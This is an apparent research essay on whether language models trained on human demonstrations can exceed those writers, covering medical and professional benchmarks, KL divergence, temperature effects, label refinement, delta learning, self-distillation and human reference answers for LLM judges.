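Suppose a clinician asks what dose of a drug to give. The rubric awards 10 points for the correct dose, 5 for a warning about kidney function and 3 for mentioning an alternative drug. A specialist who knows that the patient's kidneys are fine states only the dose and earns 10 of the 18 points. A model that mentions everything earns all 18. If the score is the share of points earned, mentioning the alternative drug adds about 17 points out of 100, while the length adjustment deducts 1.47 for the 500 characters needed to discuss it. A writer can therefore still gain by adding anything that might be in the rubric.

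But models gain little from writing more. According to OpenMFM, a higher verbosity setting added about 1,300 characters to GPT-5.4's replies and raised the unadjusted score by 3.9 points, a gain that the length penalty almost cancels. Those replies were already long, however, and a physician who wrote only three sentences might have gained much more by adding a fourth.

The rubrics do test some forms of judgement. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reran the benchmark on newer models and sorted the criteria by what they assess. The ten models it examined most closely did worst on gathering missing information and asking for clarification, with a median pass rate of 66%. They did best on adapting advice to the patient's circumstances and the resources available, with a median of 80%. The rerun included no physicians' answers, so it's unclear whether doctors would do better at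 asking questions.

A separate problem is that GPT-5.4 graded its own replies. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 under the same grader, only about a point less than GPT-5.4, so any bias towards OpenAI's models was probably small. But the grader could still have been biased towards the way chatbots write, which would have raised every model's score relative to the physicians'.

InclusionMed's results are also consistent with some favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first among the ten models in all six named medical specialties, with GPT-5.4 still grading. GPT-6 Astra came seventh on PhysicianBench, where agents work with simulated patient records and a program checks many of the results. It completed 46% of the cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. But the benchmarks also test different skills, and a model can be better at advising a doctor than at entering an order.

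OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) has since compared physicians with models without using rubrics or automatic grading. Physicians again wrote replies with unlimited time and web access but no AI, this time to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared them with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on every quality it assessed, including accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. This is strong evidence that the rubrics were not the only reason the physicians lost, although OpenAI designed and ran the study.

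The selection of conversations for HealthBench Professional also put the model at a disadvantage. Physicians rated difficulty by how well OpenAI's models had responded, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the conversations with poor responses. Even so, physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians were statistically tied on difficult conversations from ordinary clinical work.

### What the written request leaves out

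In both tests, the model starts with a request that somebody has already written. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal information, specialised company software or conversations with other people. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. The lawyer has done that part of the job before the request for a brief is written. HealthBench Professional also leaves out the constraints of a particular hospital.

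Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by shortening the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse against the experts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

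These results come from 2025 models. OpenAI's 2026 scores are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show how much the weakness on longer tasks has shrunk. But to score 84.9%, GPT-5.5 must do well on many tasks that take an expert most of a day. Vague requests are probably still the bigger problem, because even a more capable model can't use what a client said in a meeting unless someone includes it in the request.

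### Fiction, where experts' writing still improved a model

Fiction has no correct answer that a rubric could list, and readers care a lot about the quality of the prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and three chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

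When the chatbots had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio for the AI passages was 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for closeness to the author's style, where 1 means no preference. Lay readers' judgments were mixed. A company that used only crowd workers as judges could easily have missed the trained writers' large lead.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, and the expert readers' preference reversed. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. The fine-tuning had removed habits that put readers off, such as frequent clichés. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages.

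The MFA writers eventually lost to a model trained on books by better-known writers. Although those books weren't written on request, they served as demonstrations, because the model improved by learning to predict text that a skilled person had written. The experiment doesn't show that a model can write better than the author it imitates, because the authors didn't compete. It also used short passages, which are little evidence of whether a model can sustain a novel. Newer chatbots may need less help than those of 2025, but the result is good evidence that expert writing was still useful to imitate after models could beat crowd workers.

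### When an expert's answer is still worth having

Experts have also improved model answers by editing them, though the room for improvement may be shrinking. In the first HealthBench, which tested more general health conversations, doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models. By April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, newer models' unedited answers scored higher than doctors' own.

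GDPval gives an idea of what this does to an expert's working day. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who has a model try a task, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and $w$ the probability that the model's work is good enough. On the public tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ 109. With GPT-4o, the professional would have lost time overall. With GPT-5, whose $w$ was 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, and most of it still goes into doing the task. If $w$ were 84.9%, as GPT-5.5's score suggests, and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, with 109 spent on review and only 61 on the expert's own version. The calculation leaves out the cost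 of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

When a request is clear and includes all the relevant files, the average expert's answer is now usually no better than the best model's, so a company that wants good examples of such work has little reason to routinely commission them from experts. Experts still have an advantage when the answer depends on information nobody has written down for the model, and in some kinds of writing, such as literary prose in a particular author's style or translation into certain languages. They also win some comparisons on ordinary professional tasks, about one in seven against GPT-5.5. Those winning answers are worth keeping, but finding them takes a reviewer who can recognise that they are better.

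## Whether copying weaker answers limits a model, and how training can avoid it

A company that keeps commissioning answers to prompts its model already handles well will mostly be paying for weaker ones. If it then trains the model on them, the model might become worse, or at least stop improving. The imitation limit is the claim that a model trained to copy demonstrations cannot become better than the people who wrote them. The argument for it has three premises:

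1. SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model gives each answer as often as the writers do.
2. Answers drawn at random from the writers' distribution are no better, on average, than the writers' own.
3. The trained model answers users by drawing from that distribution.

The claims about the loss and the average are close to mathematical facts, but the argument fails because real models often don't draw their answers from the writers' distribution.

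### Forward and reverse KL

Minimising the SFT loss means minimising the KL divergence between the writers' answers and the model's. For a prompt $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of writers who would give answer $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

This is the forward KL. It is zero when the model matches the writers exactly and positive otherwise, which establishes the first premise. Each term is weighted by the writers' share, so the sum becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that writers often give. SFT therefore pushes the model to give some probability to every answer in the data, including the wrong ones.

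The reverse KL swaps the two distributions and takes the average over the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

It becomes large when the model writes things that the writers wouldn't, but it increases only slightly when the model never gives one of the writers' answers.

Suppose half the writers answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly between two errors. A model that gives the right answer 98% of the time and each error 1% of the time has a forward KL of 1.27 and a reverse KL of 0.60. If it always gives the right answer, the forward KL is infinite and the reverse KL is 0.69. Both KLs are zero only if the model matches the writers and is therefore wrong half the time, so switching to reverse KL doesn't remove the limit. The switch matters mainly when the model can't match the writers exactly or when training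 stops early.

### Why the average can't beat the best writer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved the second premise for an idealised case. There are $k$ writers, each equally likely to answer any prompt, and the model has unlimited data. The model $\hat f$ with the lowest loss is then the average of the writers' distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$. If $R$ is the expected quality of an answer,

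$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that samples from this average does as well as the average writer, which is a lower limit than the best writer.

The proof depends on every writer being equally likely to get every prompt. If a company sends tax questions to accountants and medication questions to nurses, the combined answers can be better than any one person could write, and so can the answers from a model that copies them.

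### Choosing the commonest answer

Developers also rarely let a model sample straight from its learned distribution. They usually set a temperature $\tau$, which changes the probabilities to

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already most probable, and near zero the model always gives the commonest answer. Below are the chances of a correct answer from a model that has copied its writers perfectly:

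| Temperature | Half the writers right, the rest split between two errors | 40% right, 60% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes that writers make separately and reinforces those they share. If most laypeople wrongly believe that each of three flatmates on a lease owes only a third of the rent, a model that picks their most common answer will always repeat that mistake.

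Zhang and colleagues tested the vote on chess. They trained small models (50 million parameters) to continue written records of games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players below a rating cutoff, which was 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models were given neither the board nor the players' ratings, and forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

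At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, which put the first about 500 points above the best players it had copied. At a temperature of 1, neither model clearly exceeded the top rating in its training data, as the proof predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to rate the 1000 model's moves and found that lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most common move avoids most of them.

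The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its data had too little variety, and the players in it did choose more similar moves in common positions. Better players may also share more of their remaining mistakes, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes. The researchers say the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

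The vote is also harder to apply to prose. Thousands of players can choose the same chess move, but a hundred people who explain a lease correctly will each write a different text. Low temperature then favours common words one token at a time, which isn't the same as favouring the most common conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that low temperature improved several language models' answers to reading questions, but those answers were only a few words long.

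### What the model had already learned

The premise that a model draws from the writers' distribution has another weakness. SFT starts from a model that has already learned from far more people than the company could hire, and a few thousand demonstrations don't replace everything it learned from them.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that human demonstrations replace hardly any of what a model learned in pretraining. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

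Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the test prompts themselves.

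LIMA shows that a model needs few demonstrations to become a usable assistant, but their quality still mattered. The researchers had picked theirs carefully. When they trained a smaller model on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers instead of 2,000 filtered ones, it scored half a point lower on average on a six-point scale.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples, and the models' scores in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising as a power law of the number of examples. Crowd workers who compare chat replies may not notice this kind of improvement, because a model can learn a pleasant format long before it becomes as good at mathematics as it could be.

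Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the dispute into a measurement. They looked for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use a pretrained model with parameters $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

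The program has to contain any examples, prompts or new parameters it uses, so its length measures how much information the adaptation adds. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it.

The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, even with the examples compressed, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. Reaching 78.4% took a much larger program, of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer ones hardly improved on that.

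Full post-training raised the score further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' best score was 58.4% with the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 82.8% with the post-trained version. Post-training had included practice problems from the same dataset, which may explain some of the difference. The hypothesis therefore seems roughly right about turning a base model into a competent assistant, but wrong about the further improvement that heavy training can bring.

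A model can become better than the people who wrote its demonstrations by learning from them what kind of answer to give and relying on pretraining for the content. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) showed this with small models in place of unreliable people. Larger models were fine-tuned on the small models' answers to mathematics problems, database queries and everyday instructions. In all four experiments, the larger model beat the one it had copied, but it also picked up some of the smaller model's errors and did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers.

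### How weaker answers do harm

Ye and colleagues started from pretrained models that couldn't yet do these tasks reliably, so even poor examples helped. Poor examples can make a model that already answers well worse. Its probabilities for all possible answers add up to one, so making a weak answer more likely leaves less probability for the others.

Suppose the model computes a score $z_y$ for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way, $\pi_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. The slope of the SFT loss is then

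$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = \pi_y - p_y$$

Training a model to copy human writers lowers the score of any answer that the model gives more often than they do. If the model is right 80% of the time and the writers 50%, the slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's score is 0.3, and training reduces that answer's probability until it reaches 50%. If 60% of the writers make the same error, that error becomes the model's most common answer, and sampling at a low temperature then makes the model wrong every time.

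Several experiments measured the damage. Both Llama experiments used the same tests, but the Qwen and Olmo experiments each used different ones, so scores for different models aren't comparable:

| Model | Answers used for SFT | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Written by weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Written by the model itself | 63.9 | 62.7 |
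| Qwen3-8B | Concise worked solutions to mathematics problems | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Medical answers without the reasoning | 31.2 | 23.5 |

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports the Llama results. Training the model on its own answers, which are no weaker than what it can already write, still lowered its score by 1.2 points. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, but training on weaker answers lowered the score by much more, 7.8 points.

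Correct examples can also do harm. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Qwen, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows it for Olmo. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer, but the examples were brief, so the models learned to reason less. Olmo's average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. An expert who writes down only the conclusion may have reasoned just as carefully, but the model copies only what is written. This affects human demonstrations in particular, because people seldom write out everything they considered.

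A developer could avoid these problems by discarding the weak answers. The methods below are meant to keep what is useful in them. Xu and colleagues did this in translation by training on the best of three versions and against the worst.

### Replacing the answers that lose a comparison

Ye and colleagues' method, iterative label refinement, treats the demonstrations as a draft that the model helps to correct. Each round has six steps:

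1. Split the prompts and their answers into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts from the other half.
4. Show a judge the stored answer and the new answer to each prompt.
5. Where the judge prefers the new answer, store it in place of the old one. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
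6. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised dataset.

The split is necessary because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its training answers when given the same prompts again. Starting each round from the pretrained model also keeps the new version from inheriting the previous version's errors.

The judge doesn't have to be very good. Let $a$ be the share of compared prompts for which only the stored answer is right, $b$ the share for which only the new one is, and $c$ the probability that the judge picks the right answer in such cases. If every preferred answer goes into the dataset, the share of correct answers changes by

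$$bc - a(1 - c)$$

This is positive when $c > a/(a+b)$. If only the new answer is right on 20 prompts in 100 and only the stored answer is right on 10, the judge has to be right just over a third of the time. If the numbers were reversed, the judge would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time. As the dataset improves, $a$ tends to grow and $b$ to shrink, so the judge has to be more accurate.

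When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without any comparison, performance fell. They suspect model collapse, the deterioration seen in models trained on unselected model output. Correctness is evidently not the only thing that matters in a training set, so a developer may still need the judge even when the new answers are better on average.

Iterative label refinement did better than DPO in all four experiments with simulated judges. DPO uses preferences to adjust the model directly, and its coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. When the judge made many mistakes, a small $\beta$ let the model learn those mistakes, while a large one kept it too close to a starting model that had itself learned from bad answers. When both the judge and the demonstrations were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

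The researchers repeated the test with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, at one to two minutes each. They also made 1,000 comparisons for each method and round, at 30 seconds to a minute each. When asked to explain the concept of a random forest, one worker described an unmapped forest in nature. A fine-tuned Llama 3 70B correctly described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and the worker who compared the two answers chose the model's.

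For about 20% of the prompts in each of the two rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. The model trained on the refined answers improved in both rounds, while DPO either improved slowly or improved quickly and then levelled off, depending on $\beta$. The pattern most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations and a reliable judge, which suggests that workers in a hurry are better at comparing answers than at writing them.

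But workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round. The model's advantage may have shrunk, or its answers may have become harder to judge within a minute. The study also made answers worse by limiting workers' time, and people who are short of time make different mistakes from people who don't understand the subject. The worker who thought of trees might have written a good answer after looking up the term, whereas someone who misunderstands a lease could write a wrong answer and then confidently pick the wrong reply in the comparison too.

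### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Iterative label refinement still ends by training the model to copy the answers it has kept. Geng and colleagues found that a model can learn from a pair of answers even if both are worse than what it could write itself, as long as the training indicates which of the two is better. They call this delta learning, after the difference (delta) in quality between the answers.

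They first tested it on something easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. The researchers trained it on answers with only two or three:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

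SFT moved the model towards three headings, which made it worse for this purpose. DPO moved it towards more headings, as in the step from two to three, and went far past three, until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO can therefore take a model beyond its examples, but the examples don't show how far it should go.

A geometric argument explains why the direction can be right when both answers are poor. Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier whose parameters form a vector, where accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the ideal one, $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label the training data, and the student learns to prefer the labels of $\theta_c$. If all the vectors have length 1 and the teachers' cosines with the ideal are $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, then

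$$(\theta_c - \theta_r) \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

This is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, even if both teachers are bad. If the teachers' cosines are 0.5 and 0.3, copying the better one would harm a student whose cosine is 0.8, but the difference between the two teachers still points partly towards the ideal.

The difference also contains errors. Training helps if

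$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine and $s$ measures how far the difference pushes the student towards mistakes it already makes. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, a student at 0.8 can tolerate an $s$ of up to 0.09, but a student at 0.95 only about 0.02. The better the model already is, the more easily shared errors cancel the benefit. In a model with many parameters, $s$ is close to zero if the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Real language models learn from much of the same text, and people share misconceptions, so their errors may be more closely related than the theory assumes.

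Delta learning nevertheless worked at full scale. Geng and colleagues trained the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B to prefer answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without anyone checking which answer in a pair was better. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which includes answers from much larger models and judgements by GPT-4o, raised its average to 63.0.

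The preferred answers mattered less than the gap. The researchers built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the gap in quality grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two kinds of pair did poorly:

- When the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, the average still rose, but only by 2.1 points.
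- When the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were paired with those of the 32- or 14-billion version, the student got worse. Training had lowered the probability of both answers in each pair, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the student to avoid good behaviour.

None of these pairs contained an answer that a person had written for the purpose, but the results suggest two uses for weak human answers. A worker could slightly improve a poor answer, which gives a pair where we know which answer is better. Or a developer could train the model to prefer its own answer to the worker's. Geng and colleagues tried something similar when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter relative. Its average score rose by only 0.4 points, but SFT on the same preferred answers had lowered it. However, if the human answer contains a fact that the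 model lacks, rejecting that answer would train the model away from the fact.

### Using a demonstration as a hint

People can read a worked solution and then solve the problem in their own way. On-policy self-distillation does something similar, using a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, while the student's contains only the question, as a user's would.

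The student writes an answer $y$ to the question $x$. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those that the teacher gives after reading the demonstration $c$ and the same beginning of the student's answer:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

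Here $D$ is a divergence such as forward or reverse KL, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Training changes only the student. "On-policy" means the training text comes from the model being trained.

Suppose the student answers the tenant's question with "If one of you stops paying, the landlord can claim" and is about to add "only that person's share". The teacher, which has the worker's reply in its prompt, gives "the full rent" a much higher probability, and training moves the student towards that continuation. The student doesn't have to adopt the worker's wording, length or order, whereas SFT would train it to reproduce the whole reply.

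Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether a model with a demonstration in its prompt makes a good teacher. On a test of software tool use, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% with the right demonstration. They read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model (KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT did (1.26). That probably helps explain why their method damaged the model's other abilities much less than SFT did.

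Self-distillation worked best where SFT had done harm. On the medical questions, SFT had lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's score from 31.2% to 23.5%, but self-distillation on the same short answers raised it to 43.7% and kept responses almost as long as before. The method can also teach facts. After self-distillation on questions about natural disasters from 2025, which the model had never seen, it answered 89% correctly in every detail, compared with 80% after SFT.

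Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to competition mathematics, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt. They compared it with SFT and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores only whether the final answer is right. These are averages over three competitions:

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best result |
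|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The best results are biased upward, because the researchers picked them from several checkpoints by their test scores. After a fixed 100 steps, the gain was large for the smallest model and slight for the 4-billion-parameter model. However, self-distillation needed much less compute than GRPO, because it used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

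The choice of divergence clearly affected the results. On one of the competitions, forward KL raised the smallest model's score from 36.7 to 43.9 after 50 steps, while reverse KL raised it only to 37.5. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but also got the best results with forward KL. This forward KL differs from the one in SFT because the target is the teacher's distribution and the text comes from the student. Training the student to cover everything the teacher might write does less harm when the teacher is better than the student.

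Zhao and colleagues also had to limit how much any one token could contribute to the loss. The teacher and student differed most on stylistic words, such as the connectives between reasoning steps. Without the limit, these words dominated training and performance collapsed.

### When self-distillation fails

Self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter model 7 points better. Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. Some student models also began answers with phrases like "Based on the text", although their prompts included no source text.

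Models that reason at length have a more serious problem. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with full mathematics solutions in the teacher's prompt, and all five got worse. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The solution caused the harm, since learning from a larger model without a solution in its prompt raised the same student to 39.2%, but adding the solution to the larger model's prompt lowered the student to 35.0%.

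This is probably because a teacher with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to search. These models often write words such as "wait" or "maybe" before they check a step or try another approach. The larger teacher tended to make those words more likely, but it made them less likely when it had the solution. Students trained by a teacher with the solution checked and backtracked less. They did at least as well as before when limited to short answers, but lost the benefit of thinking for longer.

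This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who improved some of the same models on the same competitions. But Zhao and colleagues had the student write its practice answers with the long reasoning switched off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its average stayed at about 59%, so the training did no harm but brought no gain. Kaur and colleagues also used a different divergence, which had given Zhao and colleagues weaker results. In both studies, switching off the reasoning during training avoided the damage, but the results differed on how much the method then helped.

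It is also unclear how well self-distillation works with weak demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy or non-expert ones for later work. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the basic method treats the teacher's distribution as the complete target at each token, not just a direction for improvement. If a worker's reply contains an error and the teacher repeats it, the student will learn it. A strong model may recognise and ignore the error, but it is least likely to do so on subjects where it needs the worker's help.

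Kaur and colleagues found that the students stayed closer to their original performance on long answers when the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer to a problem rather than a longer hint, though they gained less on short answers. If a model already writes and reasons well, a company might therefore do better to ask an expert for the one fact or result the model is missing than for a complete reply.

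## Human answers as a source of information from outside the model

A person may know something that even a much better model couldn't work out from the question. Suppose a factory manager asks a model why a bottling machine keeps leaking. The model gives a reasonable, well-organised list of checks, starting with worn seals. A technician who has opened the machine writes, "not seals, did them tues. hose rubs new bracket when hot". Most judges would prefer the model's answer, but only the technician's note gives the cause of the leak.

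Grounding means tying training or evaluation to information that does not come from the model being trained or judged. A human answer can provide grounding even if it is written less well than the model's. It may contain a fact about one machine or a local practice, such as how a particular court expects lawyers to format an appeal. It may also contain a decision, such as a shop's policy of accepting returns for 45 days, which a model can't deduce because the number depends on what somebody chose.

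The information a model gains from an answer depends on the probability it gave that answer beforehand, not on the answer's style. If the model gives the rubbing hose a probability of 1 in 100, learning that the hose is the cause provides $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, whether the note is elegant or barely readable. But the model could give a false answer the same low probability, so the writer also has to be right.

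To teach the fact without the spelling, developers can give the human answer to the judge that scores the model's answers.

### How a reference answer helps an LLM judge

An LLM judge usually sees a question and one or two answers. To tell whether an answer is correct, it has to work out the correct answer itself, so it is likely to fail on the questions it would get wrong. If its prompt includes a reference answer, it only has to compare each answer with the reference.

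Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured the difference on 200 questions. Experts in business and finance wrote 160 of them, along with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, whose reference answers the researchers corrected by hand. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges and had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct.

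The researchers measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. The table separates the questions that the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong:

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer as reference | Right: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer as reference | Wrong: human reference |
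|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Using its own answer as a reference gave a judge no new information, and usually made its verdicts worse on questions it had got wrong. An average over all questions can hide this problem, because a judge that answers most of a benchmark correctly will look reliable overall. Human references helped every judge, especially on the questions it had got wrong. They also reduced the judges' tendency to mark their own wrong answers as correct.

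The analysts also had the human reference solutions, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from reading the same text. The researchers had checked each business and finance reference at least twice, so the judge and the analysts probably didn't share many errors.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2024) avoided this overlap by having annotators compare pairs of model answers to 438 everyday instructions without seeing the human-written answers. Adding the human-written answer to an LLM judge's prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with the annotators from 59.4% to 62.6%. For the best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreement rose from 66.2% to 67.9%, or by about 30 of the 1,752 comparisons. The annotators agreed with one another only 67.0% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

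The small average gain combines large gains and losses. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text and from 66.8% to 73.8% on questions about tables of numbers. It got worse at brainstorming, where a good list of ideas may share nothing with the reference. It also got worse at checking facts, which is harder to explain because a reference should help there. The smallest judge got worse overall, perhaps because it couldn't use the extra text properly.

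Lyu and colleagues then replaced the human references with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered every judge's agreement with the annotators. Yet the same judges all strongly preferred model answers when comparing them directly with human ones. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges simply like the style of machine-written text, in which case the human answers may not have been worse. Either way, a developer who discarded the human answers because of their low win rate would have lost the better references.

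### References from stronger models

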